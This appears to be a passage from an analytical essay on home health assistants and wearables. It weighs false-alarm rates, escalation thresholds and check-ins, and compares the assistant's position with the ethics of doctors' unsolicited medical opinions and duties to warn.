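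Across two studies of everyday wear, Shah and colleagues recorded one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years. The detector in *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* (Demirel, Akay and colleagues, 2026) was up to 97.1% accurate, but it gave one false detection an hour and had no check-in. If a check-in had stopped 15 out of every 16 of those detections, each wearer's watch would still have made one or two false calls a day.

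Google's design also relies heavily on check-ins to avoid needless emergency calls. Shah and Sunshine write that in one study the watch reached the check-in stage 16 times, and wearers cleared 15 of those alerts. Without the check-ins, the study would have produced 16 needless calls instead of one. With only 16 cases, the true share that wearers clear could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

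Some causes of false alarms also make the wearer less likely to answer the watch's check-in. According to Google, the watch can lose the pulse when someone falls asleep on their arm, and a heavy sleeper may not notice the vibration. It can also fail to detect that the wearer has taken it off, and an owner who is in the garden won't answer a watch lying on a bedside table.

### What a million wearers would produce

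At one false call per 21.67 user-years, devices worn by a million people would make about 46,000 false calls a year, or 126 a day. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false call. A standard 95% interval runs from about one false call per 4 user-years to one per 860 user-years.

The product's instructions give a different rate, one false call per 7.75 user-years, from 131 people in one study. The two figures probably describe the same false call. The published paper combines two studies, and if the second had no false calls, it would only add about 14 user-years. The longer period gives the better estimate, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower than either figure.

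| Basis | One false call per | False calls a year among a million wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies combined | 21.67 user-years | About 46,000 |
| Product instructions | 7.75 user-years | About 129,000 |
| Combined studies, low end of the interval | 860 user-years | About 1,200 |
| Combined studies, high end of the interval | 4 user-years | About 257,000 |

Google also expresses the result as a specificity of 99.965% per day, which is the same rate as one false call per 7.75 years. (The interval given with it, 99.980% to 99.999%, must be a mistake, because it doesn't contain the estimate.) Even at that specificity, a device worn every day by a million people would make 129,000 false calls a year, because it would be worn for a total of 365 million days.

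The number of real arrests the detector would catch is harder to estimate. Shah and Sunshine say that capturing hundreds of loss-of-pulse events would take millions of person-years, which suggests roughly 100 to 500 events a year among a million people. If every event were unwitnessed and happened while the person was wearing the watch, a detector with 67% sensitivity would catch about 67 to 336 of them.

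Combined with the 46,000 false calls, this means that between one call in 690 and one in 140 would be real. At the most favourable end of the interval, with only 1,200 false calls, the share would rise to between one in 18 and one in 4 or 5, so most calls would still be false.

The real share may be lower still, because Google excludes people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease, and they are the most likely to need the feature. Google also hasn't tested it on people with diagnosed cognitive impairment, a group that could soon include the man in Case B.

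The watch's calls can be worthwhile even if few of them are for real arrests, because an unwitnessed cardiac arrest is nearly always fatal. In and around Seattle, 20% of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. Shah and Sunshine calculate from this that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save one life. At that rate, the watch would save about 11 to 54 lives a year per million wearers, with 860 to 4,300 false calls for each life saved.

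That is probably too optimistic. A bystander can start chest compressions at once, while a watch can only call someone who may be ten minutes away. According to Shah and Sunshine, the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation. People whose arrests are witnessed may also differ in other ways from those who collapse alone.

### What a false call costs

Emergency centres have already had trouble with automatic calls. In the winter of 2022–23, Apple's car-crash detection repeatedly called American emergency centres when skiers fell over, and Apple adjusted the software. In 2023, British police complained about a surge in silent 999 calls from Android phones. Owners were accidentally triggering a new shortcut that dials for help after five presses of the side button. Neither feature was detecting illness, but both show how a small error rate per phone can cause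 serious problems for a call centre when millions of people have the same software.

A call centre can filter out some mistakes. Shah and Sunshine point out that in many countries trained staff assess emergency calls before sending anyone. After talking to emergency services in North America, Shah and Sunshine designed the watch's message to include the suspected problem, the location and the fact that a wearable detected it.

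The filter is weak for this kind of call, however. The call-taker hears a recording and can speak to the wearer only if the wearer taps a button. Someone who didn't respond to 35 seconds of vibration and noise is unlikely to tap it, whether they are in cardiac arrest or asleep in the next room. A suspected arrest is also among the most urgent calls a centre receives, so waiting for more information could be fatal. If each of the 46,000 false calls occupied one crew for half an hour, they would use 23,000 crew-hours a year.

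A false alarm can also harm the person at home. Suppose the woman in Case A is just stretching her back without her hearing aids in. She doesn't hear the check-in, an ambulance arrives, and the crew may have to break open the door when nobody answers. She then has strangers in her kitchen, a broken lock, and perhaps a trip to hospital to rule out a stroke. One participant in Fleming and Brayne's Cambridge study hadn't pressed her pendant alarm because she feared ending up in hospital.

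After that, she might turn the feature off, which takes a few taps on a phone. Sensitivity figures don't capture this loss of benefit. If false calls led a quarter of wearers to switch off a detector that catches 67% of arrests, it would catch 50% across the original group.

### Do people stop responding?

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. The evidence for it with home detectors is mostly indirect. Bagalà and colleagues say that monitoring services have rejected automatic fall detectors mainly because of false alarms. Kamo and colleagues warn that such alarms add to carers' work and reduce their confidence in the system. Junca and Junca state that people switch off a detector that interrupts the household twice a day. None of them measured how response times changed as alarms accumulated, so the size of the effect is unknown.

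When an alarm is rarely real, people probably become slower to respond to it. If one alarm in 100 is real, there is a 60% chance that the first 50 will all be false. A daughter who drives across town for the first few will reasonably start to phone first, and later to finish her dinner before phoning. After a year of this, she may assume the alarm is false even when her father has really fallen.

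Check-ins spare her most of those journeys, but the person at home has to answer them. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a robot dog that gives the person 60 seconds to respond when it sees them lying down or with their eyes closed, so dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa can trigger a check. Once the person says "okay", the robot ignores that sign until it clears, so a long nap leads to only one question. The developers haven't yet measured how often it would interrupt an ordinary day. Someone who naps every afternoon could still have to answer it hundreds of times a year, and may start saying "okay" out of habit, even after a fall.

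## How sure must it be before it acts?

An assistant can be right to call an ambulance even when there is probably no emergency, because missing a real one usually does far more harm than a needless visit. How much doubt it should accept depends on how the two harms compare.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability of an emergency, B the good that a call does if the emergency is real, and C the harm it does if there is no emergency. On average, calling is better than doing nothing when

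p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If a justified call does as much good as a false call does harm, the assistant should be more than 50% sure before it calls. If the good is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 5%, and if it is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%.

B is the harm the call prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm of the emergency. If a neighbour is about to drop in on the woman in Case A anyway, a call gets her help only a few minutes sooner. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which leaving a sick person untreated has a harm score of 95. Treating them still scores 15, since some patients do badly even with treatment. Treating a healthy person scores 5, and leaving them alone scores 0. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

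Doctors have reasoned like this for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and test first in between, where the result could change the decision. A home assistant can likewise check in with the person when the answer could change whether it acts.

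Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the same reasoning to software that acts on a user's behalf. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A needless question usually bothers the user less than a needless action, but when the user does want the action, asking first is slightly worse than just doing it. LookOut therefore had a higher threshold for acting than for asking.

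Several of Horvitz's twelve principles suit health signs well. Software should ask the user about important doubts, but take into account how much asking would bother them. It should do less when it is unsure, choose moments when the user has attention to spare, and be easy to stop. But LookOut's response to silence would be dangerous in a home. It treated silence as a sign that the user was busy, so it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A home assistant should do more if someone lying on the kitchen floor doesn't answer.

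### A threshold for each rung

Each rung of the escalation ladder has its own B and C, so each has its own threshold. The values below are made up for Case A, where one point equals the bother of a needless question.

| Step | Harm if she is fine | Good if it is an emergency | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
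| Message a named contact | 20 | 600 | 3% | 4% |
| Call emergency services | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 17% |

The last column matters most, because the assistant is choosing between several actions. At a 12% chance of emergency, calling an ambulance is better than doing nothing, but messaging the son next door is better still. If she has no contact who could come, calling an ambulance only has to be better than asking the question, so its threshold drops from 17% to about 10%. An assistant should therefore call an ambulance on weaker evidence for someone who has nobody nearby.

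The thresholds also depend on the sign. If her heart has stopped, a daughter across town can do little, so the assistant should skip that step. In Case B, an ambulance would do the man no good, so the benefit B is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no amount of evidence would justify calling one. Telling him what the assistant has noticed could help, for instance if a new medicine is causing the confusion, and the threshold for telling him depends on how much it would worry him.

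The assistant also has time to wait in Case B. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of proactive agents, treats silence as a choice with its own value because it leaves time for more observation. Another month of evidence might show that the man's memory lapses stopped when he began sleeping better. In Case A, each minute spent observing could make the outcome worse.

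All of this assumes that the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 5% of the situations it rates at 5% turn out to be emergencies. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested calibrated and uncalibrated estimates in a system that offers unprompted help with coding, writing and daily life. With uncalibrated estimates of need, a threshold set by weighing missed help against unwanted offers caught only 39% of the moments when help was wanted, and 40% of the resulting offers were unwanted. A fixed threshold of 50% caught 92%, with 28% of offers unwanted. The full system, which included training for calibration, caught 99%, with 23% of offers unwanted.

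Calibration is harder for rare emergencies. To check whether a 1% estimate is accurate, developers would need hundreds of situations with that estimate, and only a few of them would be real emergencies.

### What a check-in buys

Suppose the thud and the woman's stillness leave a 5% chance of an emergency. The assistant asks whether she is okay. Assume that 90% of people in an emergency don't answer, and that 1 in 16 of the others don't either, which is the rate at which wearers failed to clear Google's Loss of Pulse alerts. For 1,000 alarms like hers, the results would be:

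| | No answer | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No emergency | 59 | 891 | 950 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

If she doesn't answer, the chance of an emergency rises from 5% to 45 in 104, or about 43%. If she does, it falls to 5 in 896, or about 0.6%. With the made-up values above, a 43% chance is high enough to justify an ambulance, and a 0.6% chance is too low to justify another question.

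The 43% is uncertain because the true rate behind that 1 in 16 could be as high as 30%, and silence would then raise the chance to only about 14%. The higher rate might be more accurate for the woman in Case A, because she may not have her hearing aids in.

Asking again in the same way adds little, because a woman who didn't hear the first question probably won't hear the second either. A second silence would raise the chance from 43% to about 92% only if the two silences were independent. A flashing lamp, a buzzing watch or a ringing telephone would be a better second attempt, because it could reach someone who didn't hear the question.

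Yoon (2026), in *Ask Before It Tells*, describes a bedside robot that shows a text prompt and waits eight seconds for a response such as a wave. If it gets none, it repeats both steps, and if there is still no response, it sends an alert after about 21 seconds. Both prompts appear on a screen, so someone lying face down could miss them. The robot also ignores a response that comes while the prompt is still appearing, so a person who waves immediately has to wave again.

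A check-in can't help if the detector misses the sign. Yoon recorded one actor in 28 short clips. The better detector would have prompted a check-in for 12 of the 16 clips that showed distress and 2 of the 8 ordinary ones. The robot would have stayed silent in the other four distress clips, three of which showed the actor clutching their chest. A second detector, which had scored 97.7% on a standard set of videos, would have prompted a check-in for only 2 of the 16 distress clips.

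### What waiting costs

A check-in takes time, which matters most when the heart has stopped. Shah and Sunshine's figure was a 7% to 10% fall in survival for every minute without resuscitation. If that is a proportional fall, the delays in existing designs cost this much:

| Wait before the alert | Share of the chance of survival lost |
|---|---|
| 21 seconds (Yoon's robot) | 3% to 4% |
| 35 seconds (Google's check-in and countdown for a lost pulse) | 4% to 6% |
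| 60 seconds | 7% to 10% |
| 90 seconds (Apple and Google watches after a hard fall) | 10% to 15% |

If a person in cardiac arrest would have a 20% chance of survival with an immediate call, waiting one minute reduces that chance to between 18% and 18.6%. This means one extra death in every 50 to 70 such arrests.

*Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) found a slightly slower decline among 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had a witnessed cardiac arrest with a rhythm that a shock can correct. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower chance of surviving to leave hospital. But 84% of these patients received chest compressions before the ambulance came. Someone alone at home gets none, so their chances probably fall faster.

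How much a minute's delay matters also depends on where the person lives. Johansen, Krumsvik and Slettvoll (2026), in *Timing is survival*, simulated earlier calls in four Norwegian municipalities, assuming that survival falls by 7% per minute. Calling one minute earlier raised survival by 3.5 percentage points in Bergen, where an ambulance takes about 10 minutes, but by only 0.7 points on the islands of Lurøy, where it takes 33. The simulation is too optimistic, because it implies that everyone would survive if help arrived instantly. It gives Bergen a survival rate of 48%, while *Recruiting and Training Junior Medical Students as Basic Life Support Instructors* reports a rate of around 10% across Europe. The comparison between places is still useful. Where help is far away, delaying the call for a short check-in causes fewer deaths, although a neighbour who can start compressions becomes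 more important.

If the assistant calls immediately for all 1,000 alarms, it makes 50 justified calls and 950 false ones. If it asks first and calls only when nobody answers, it makes 45 justified calls and 59 false ones. Asking avoids 891 false calls, but five people in trouble get no ambulance and the other 45 wait longer. If the wait takes a minute and reduces the benefit to each of those 45 by 10%, the total loss across all 50 people is 9.5 times B.

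Asking first is then better as long as B is less than about 94 times C. For a suspected cardiac arrest, the limit rises to about 180 times C, because someone whose heart has stopped can't answer that they are fine. Shah and Sunshine estimated that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save one life. If a watch's call did as much good as a witness, asking first would be better unless saving one life mattered more than avoiding about 1,070 false calls. For most detectors, fewer than 5% of suspected arrests are real, which makes asking first even more valuable.

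Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) tell a bystander who finds someone unresponsive to call 999 immediately. Under the previous guidelines, the bystander had to confirm abnormal breathing before calling. Now they check breathing while waiting for an answer, and the call handler helps. A home assistant can't follow this rule exactly, because a bystander can shake someone's shoulder to see whether they react, while a speaker can only make a noise. But the rule suggests that once an assistant has good evidence that someone is unresponsive, it should call without collecting more.

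### When an answer misleads

An assistant could mistake a person's answer for a sign that all is well. A stroke can take away a person's speech, or leave them able to talk but unaware that anything is wrong. Someone in shock from internal bleeding, with too little blood reaching their organs, may talk normally for a while and then collapse. A confused person may say "yes" to any question, and an assistant may mishear people with dementia.

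Other people answer clearly but understate the problem. *From Companion to Guardian*, the robot-dog paper, says that many older people don't press their alarms because they don't want to burden others. It cites the Stuttgart interviews, although the main reason people gave there was independence. Either motive could lead someone with a broken hip to say "I'm fine". An informed refusal of help is different, because the person may fully understand the danger.

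If 40% of people in an emergency say they are fine, 20 of the 50 in the example would do so. An "okay" would then leave a 2.2% chance of an emergency, nearly four times as high as before. With the made-up values above, that justifies asking again but not messaging a contact.

A better check-in would ask for something hard to do when hurt. Asking "Can you stand up and come over here?" tests movement as well as speech, and a full sentence gives the assistant more to judge than a single word. The assistant should also keep watching after the answer. If the woman says she is fine but is still on the floor five minutes later, the assistant should treat that as new evidence.

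### A robot that shortens its deadline

The robot dog, which researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney described in November 2026, puts many of these ideas into fixed rules. A webcam and a microphone look for four signs, and each has a weight:

| Sign | How the system recognises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | The body drops sharply within 1.2 seconds | 0.55 |
| Distressed speech | Phrases such as "I fell" or "I cannot get up" | 0.50 |
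| Lying down | For 5 seconds | 0.35 |
| Closed eyes | For 5 seconds | 0.25 |

The system adds up the weights of the signs that are present, up to 1. A score of 0.50 or more counts as high risk, 0.70 as critical and 0.90 as severe. Lying down or closed eyes alone would score below 0.50, but a separate rule counts either sign as high risk.

At any of these levels, the robot stops what it is doing, turns on a yellow light and asks, "Are you okay?" It waits 60 seconds for an answer at high risk, 40 at critical and 20 at severe. If the person says "help", it raises the alarm immediately. The alarm is a loud noise and a spoken warning, with optional emails and texts to chosen contacts. The robot doesn't call an ambulance, so a false alarm does less harm than one from a watch.

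When a new sign appears, the system works out a new deadline from that moment and keeps whichever deadline is earlier. New evidence can therefore shorten the wait but never extend it. If the woman in Case A fell in front of the camera and stayed down, the sequence might run like this:

| Seconds since the fall was detected | New sign | Score | Risk level | Alarm due at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fall | 0.55 | High | 60 seconds |
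| 6.9 | Lying down | 0.90 | Severe | 26.9 seconds |
| 10 | Closed eyes | 1.00 | Severe | 26.9 seconds |

The 6.9 seconds is the average from the researchers' staged falls, and the closed eyes are added for illustration. A new 20-second wait starting at 10 seconds would end at 30 seconds, so the system keeps the earlier deadline and sounds the alarm at 26.9 seconds.

The rule is useful because the system keeps a fall in memory for only 30 seconds. Without the rule, an unconscious woman could seem to become safer just because time had passed. But the rule also means that signs of recovery don't stop the countdown. If she gets up and goes to look for her hearing aids, it continues until she says "okay" or presses a button. Google's watch handles this better because movement cancels its check-in.

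The researchers ran 105 automated trials by feeding made-up signs directly into the software, and all gave the expected result. In another 25 trials, one researcher acted out falls, lying down and closed eyes in front of a camera about 1.2 metres away. The timing followed the rules each time. No older people took part. The results show that the software follows its rules but give no evidence that the rules are good.

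### What happens when someone is asleep

If a man dozes off in his armchair and sleeps through the robot's question, the alarm goes off after a minute. To stop it, he would have to wake up and say "reset" twice within ten seconds. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa, and repeating the question before the alarm. If he naps every day and sleeps through one question in ten, his contacts could get about 36 false alarms a year.

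The threshold calculation shows that the system is wrong to give closed eyes the same 60-second wait as a fall, because closed eyes are much weaker evidence of an emergency. The researchers say the score isn't a calibrated probability, so 0.55 doesn't mean a 55% chance.

Silence is also much weaker evidence of an emergency when the person may be asleep. In the earlier example, people in an emergency were about 14 times as likely to stay silent as people who were fine. If half of sleepers don't wake up for the question, that ratio drops to 1.8. Suppose 1 in 10,000 episodes of closed eyes is an emergency. After a minute of silence, the chance is still less than 2 in 10,000, far too low to justify alerting anyone.

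Yoon's robot avoids most of these alarms because its collapse rule requires a recent change from upright to horizontal, so someone lying still in bed doesn't trigger it. But the same rule could miss a person who loses consciousness in bed. A louder second question might work better for both robots, since it would wake most sleepers and make continued silence more worrying.

The UNSW system has a more serious problem when the person does answer. Once the person says "okay," it stops asking about continued lying, wherever they are. If the woman in Case A has broken her hip and says she's okay, the robot won't ask again unless a new sign appears, such as another fall, a distress phrase or five seconds of closed eyes. If she lies there quietly with her eyes open, she could have a long lie instead of a quick rescue. The system should treat a floor differently from a sofa and ask again if the person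 is still on the floor after a few minutes.

### Who decides what B and C are?

Even with a perfect detector, someone would have to decide how much a rescue is worth and how bad a false call is. LookOut's users could set these values or choose the two thresholds directly. Letting users choose works well for check-ins, because the person who chooses more questions also has to answer them.

People also disagree about B. Van den Beuken, van Schuppen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Users' Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection*, surveyed 1,005 Dutch smartwatch owners and 1,344 patients at higher risk of cardiac arrest. About three quarters of each group would use a watch that detects an arrest and calls for help. Among those who were unsure or unwilling, the most common reason was not wanting to be resuscitated. For people who don't want to be resuscitated, B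 is negative if their heart stops, so no probability of an arrest is high enough to justify a call. They might still want an ambulance for a broken hip, so a single setting for all emergencies would be too crude.

C is harder to leave to the user, because other people bear much of the burden of false calls. A wearer might reasonably accept one false call in about 22 years for a chance of rescue, but if a million wearers do, the ambulance service has to deal with about 46,000 false calls a year and has no say in the setting. A manufacturer that chooses the default has its own interests, since a missed death could damage its reputation while the public pays for the wasted journeys.

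Some limits probably shouldn't depend on B and C. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a fixed condition, so an assistant first removes every action it has no authority to take, then compares the rest. Even a large expected benefit can't justify an action the person hasn't authorised, and the assistant can't infer permission from how the person behaves.

The formula also works only if harms to different people can be added together. If B is 100 times C, then 101 broken locks outweigh one justified call. Some people would accept that, but others would say that no number of broken locks can outweigh a life. Even on the second view, false calls matter, because an ambulance crew sent to the wrong house may reach someone else too late. A woman who lives alone can reasonably risk her own lock for a better chance of rescue, but a false call may also delay an ambulance for a neighbor who never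 agreed to that risk.

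## What do doctors owe people who did not ask?

When a clinician tells someone, without being asked, that they may be ill, ethicists call it an unsolicited medical opinion. The usual example is a doctor who sees a suspicious mole on a stranger. Such opinions are the closest human precedent for an assistant that notices a health sign.

*The unsolicited ominous diagnosis* (2012), an article in a dermatology journal, describes a real case. A surgeon was buying clothes for his wife when he noticed an uneven dark patch on the shop owner's arm. He suspected melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads. He waited until the shop was less crowded, asked to speak to the owner in private, and told her he was a surgeon and was concerned. He also gave her the name of a dermatologist, who found an early melanoma. The owner hadn't known the patch was dangerous.

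The surgeon probably had no legal duty to say anything. The article cites a Texas case, St. John v. Pope, for the rule that professionals don't owe their skills to everyone they meet. Speaking may even be legally riskier than staying silent, because Good Samaritan laws protect people who help in an emergency and probably don't cover a remark about a mole.

*Ethical Considerations of Unsolicited Medical Opinion in Movement Disorders* (Araújo, Kole and colleagues, 2023) begins with a medical student who warned a hockey team manager about a mole on his neck. It was a melanoma, and the story made headlines worldwide. Successes like this are weak evidence that doctors should speak up, because people mostly retell the cases in which the doctor was right, not those in which someone lost sleep over a harmless freckle. Still, some people are grateful even for a false alarm. One Olympic swimmer appreciated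 a dermatologist's warning about a mole that proved benign.

### When should a doctor speak?

In 1985 Moseley proposed five conditions for offering an unsolicited opinion:

1. The person faces a serious, impending risk to their health.
2. The doctor is fairly certain of the diagnosis.
3. The condition might otherwise go untreated.
4. A reasonable person would want to know.
5. Something can be done, even if it only relieves symptoms.

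Moseley argued that if all five hold, the doctor has a strict obligation to speak. He added that when a condition is grave enough, the doctor should speak even when less certain.

This proviso agrees with the threshold formula, p > C / (B + C). A more serious health problem usually means a larger B, so speaking is worthwhile at a lower probability. The third and fifth conditions also concern B, since a warning does little good if the person is already being treated or nothing can help. The fourth condition instead concerns what people want to know. A doctor can't look up a stranger's wishes, so Moseley used those of a reasonable person.

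Ratzan, in the same journal issue, set three conditions. The doctor must see a high probability of a potentially serious disease and have the knowledge to interpret the sign. The sign must also be latent, meaning the stranger couldn't readily tell it was dangerous and probably wouldn't find out before symptoms began. A woman who knows her mole is dangerous but can't arrange treatment could meet Moseley's third condition but not Ratzan's.

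*Melanoma in the shopping mall* (Preller and Salloch, 2018) gives a utilitarian argument for a broader duty. Doctors must offer their opinion if they can prevent a possible loss of well-being without sacrificing anything of equal value. A few awkward minutes clearly matter less than a life. But almost any mole could mean a loss of well-being, so the argument must also include the worry and needless biopsies that follow mistaken warnings. Weighing those harms by their probability makes the argument much the same as the threshold calculation. When an assistant speaks up, nearly all the harm falls on the listener, so ignoring that harm would justify mentioning almost any mole.

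Others put more weight on privacy and the distress a warning can cause. In *Balancing beneficence and autonomy*, Verma, Koch and colleagues (2024) find no agreement in the literature and ask for clearer standards.

### Signs of a disease that has no cure

Movement disorders are closer to Case B than melanoma is. A neurologist may notice that a stranger swings one arm less than the other and has a slight tremor, which can be early signs of Parkinson's disease. There is usually no emergency and often no treatment that slows the disease. Araújo and colleagues point out that James Parkinson's 1817 essay described six patients, three of whom he spotted in the street.

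The paper lists eight arguments for speaking and ten against. An early diagnosis gives someone time to plan, can spare them pointless tests, and may reach a person who would never have seen a specialist. But the neurologist may be wrong, or the person may already know. Some diagnoses carry stigma, and some people would rather not know about an incurable disease.

Araújo and colleagues apply these arguments to four imagined encounters. They lean towards saying nothing to a man with a twisted neck who is enjoying dinner with friends. They might favour telling a young person who leaves an orthopaedic clinic with signs of parkinsonism, if the neurologist could observe the person for longer and speak privately. In the third case, a man who needs a medical report after a car crash shows signs of a fatal brain disease. They suggest arranging a separate neurology appointment, since a diagnosis in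 the report could affect his compensation.

In the hardest encounter, a doctor at a wedding notices that a guest's father seems to have Huntington's disease, which is inherited. The guest is talking about starting a family. Speaking up could help the guest plan, but he may have chosen not to learn his own genetic status. Araújo and colleagues suggest privately offering to arrange an appointment for the father.

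They also recommend telling the person that one has made a medical observation before saying what it is. This gives the person only a partial chance to refuse, because someone who hears a neurologist ask "May I share it with you?" already knows that something may be wrong.

### What doctors and the public think

In *Professional and public attitudes towards unsolicited medical intervention*, Zwitter, Nilstun and colleagues (1999) presented three scenarios to doctors, medical students and members of the public. They surveyed 748 people in Denmark, 229 in Austria, 192 in Sweden and 112 in Slovenia.

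In the first scenario, a doctor is driving his daughter to a dance competition and reaches a road accident before any ambulance or police. If he stops for half an hour, she will miss the competition. In the second, a doctor on a bus sits next to a 50-year-old woman with a dark spot on her face and strongly suspects melanoma. The doctor has to get off in a few minutes. In the third, researchers test donated blood without telling the donors and find that a 20-year-old woman carries a gene that makes breast cancer very likely. A second laboratory confirms the result.

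The table shows the percentage who answered that the doctor would or should act.

| Country | Accident: doctors / public | Melanoma: doctors / public | Cancer gene: doctors / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 94 / 97 | 17 / 26 | 28 / 58 |
| Slovenia | 99 / 100 | 25 / 45 | 61 / 73 |
| Sweden | 91 / 94 | 26 / 49 | 28 / 54 |
| Austria | 99 / 100 | 41 / 51 | 78 / 79 |

In every country, the public favoured speaking up about the melanoma more than doctors did, but Austria was the only country where a majority of the public favoured it, and that majority was narrow. In Denmark, 52% of the public said the doctor should not speak.

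Part of the gap may come from the wording, since doctors said what they would do, while the others said what a doctor should do. But the students answered the same question as the public, and only 17% of Swedish students said yes, compared with 49% of the Swedish public. Another 52% of the Swedish students were unsure.

More of the public wanted the doctor to disclose the gene than the melanoma, even though the researchers had tested the blood without the donor's knowledge. This may be because the laboratories were sure of the result, or because the donor couldn't have found out for herself, while the woman on the bus could have seen the melanoma in a mirror. The survey can't separate these explanations.

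### Findings that nobody was looking for

The blood test is an example of an incidental finding, something researchers discover about a participant's health while studying something else. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (Yom-Tov and Cherlow, 2020) describes how genetic researchers commonly handle these findings. They look for mutations that are common, that have treatments that could save a life, and that a person can make a decision about without understanding much genetics. If they find one, they tell the participant to see a genetic counsellor and give no advice themselves.

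An assistant could also work from a short list of signs, chosen in advance, and send people to someone qualified. Ethics committees often recommend fully anonymous genetic studies, in which the researchers don't know whom to tell about a finding. An assistant doesn't have that option, because it usually knows whose home it is in.

Most people seem to want someone to be told. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, 98 patients said what researchers should do if they discovered health information about them. Sixty-six wanted the researchers to tell both them and their doctor, 22 wanted only their doctor told, 8 wanted to be the only one told, and 2 wanted nothing done. The 22 preferred a message to a clinician over hearing the news directly, which reverses the order of the escalation ladder. But these patients already had a doctor treating them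 for cancer, and the man in Case B may barely know his doctor.

### When other people are in danger

A duty to warn requires a professional to disclose a danger, usually to someone else, despite confidentiality. The idea that doctors may sometimes break a confidence is older than the duty. According to a 1972 article in The Spectator, if a train driver refuses to tell his employers about a medical condition, his doctor could tell them after letting the driver know first.

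The best-known duty comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

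Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after a therapy patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. One dissenting judge argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists. A home assistant faces a similar problem, since a man who thinks his speaker reports him may stop talking near it.

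The Tarasoff duty protects other people from the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who hadn't warned a couple that their daughter might kill herself. Tarasoff therefore gives little support for telling a daughter about her father's memory problems for his own good.

Driving is different, because a driver with dementia can kill someone else. California requires doctors to report dementia diagnoses to the local health officer, who informs the licensing authority. Many other American states allow such reports but don't require them. In Britain, drivers must report the diagnosis themselves. If a patient is unfit to drive and won't stop, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells the doctor to inform the licensing agency.

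These rules depend on a doctor's assessment, and the man in Case B hasn't had one. Losing his place in a recipe is also weak evidence of how he drives. If he does drive, the assistant has a stronger reason to suggest a check-up soon, but not enough evidence to report him. It would have grounds to report a gas leak in his block of flats, because his neighbours would be in immediate danger and the leak itself would be the evidence.

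### Moseley's conditions in the two cases

| Condition | Case A: the woman on the floor | Case B: the man who repeats himself |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, impending risk | Yes, if she has collapsed | Serious if it is dementia, but rarely urgent |
| Fair certainty | Low before a check-in, higher if she doesn't answer | High that he repeats himself, low about why |
| Might go untreated | Yes, if she is alone | Yes, if nobody else has noticed |
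| A reasonable person would want to know | Nearly everyone would want help | People disagree |
| Something can be done | Usually | Yes for depression, a medicine or poor sleep; less for dementia |

Certainty is the weak point in Case A. In the earlier example, the chance of an emergency was 5% before a check-in and about 43% after she failed to answer, and neither is "fairly certain". Moseley's proviso allows for this uncertainty because the danger is so grave.

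But his conditions are about telling the person, and the woman may be unable to hear. The road accident is a better precedent. In every country surveyed, at least nine in ten doctors said they would stop to help at one. Doctors who stop assume that injured people would consent to help if they could. The same assumption supports calling an ambulance for the woman unless she has said she doesn't want one.

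For the man in Case B, the answer depends on what the assistant says. "You may have dementia" fails the second condition, because several other causes fit the evidence. The assistant can be sure of a statement like "You've asked me that question several times this morning, and it might be worth mentioning to your doctor," which could lead to treatment for any of the causes. Even so, the risk is not impending, so Moseley's strict obligation doesn't clearly apply. The conditions make speaking reasonable but don't show that silence would be wrong. It is harder to say whether the assistant should name dementia at all.

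### How an assistant differs from a doctor on a bus

A doctor on a bus sees a stranger once and has a few minutes to decide whether to speak. An assistant that has listened to someone for four months has much more evidence of how that person has changed, and it can wait for a private moment. It therefore has a stronger reason than the doctor to raise the concern eventually, but less reason to do so right away.

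An assistant that checks someone regularly also has more chances to be wrong than a doctor who happens to notice a mole on a fellow bus passenger. Suppose an assistant checks for 20 conditions every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy person. If the errors are independent, that person has a 91% chance of at least one false warning within a year.

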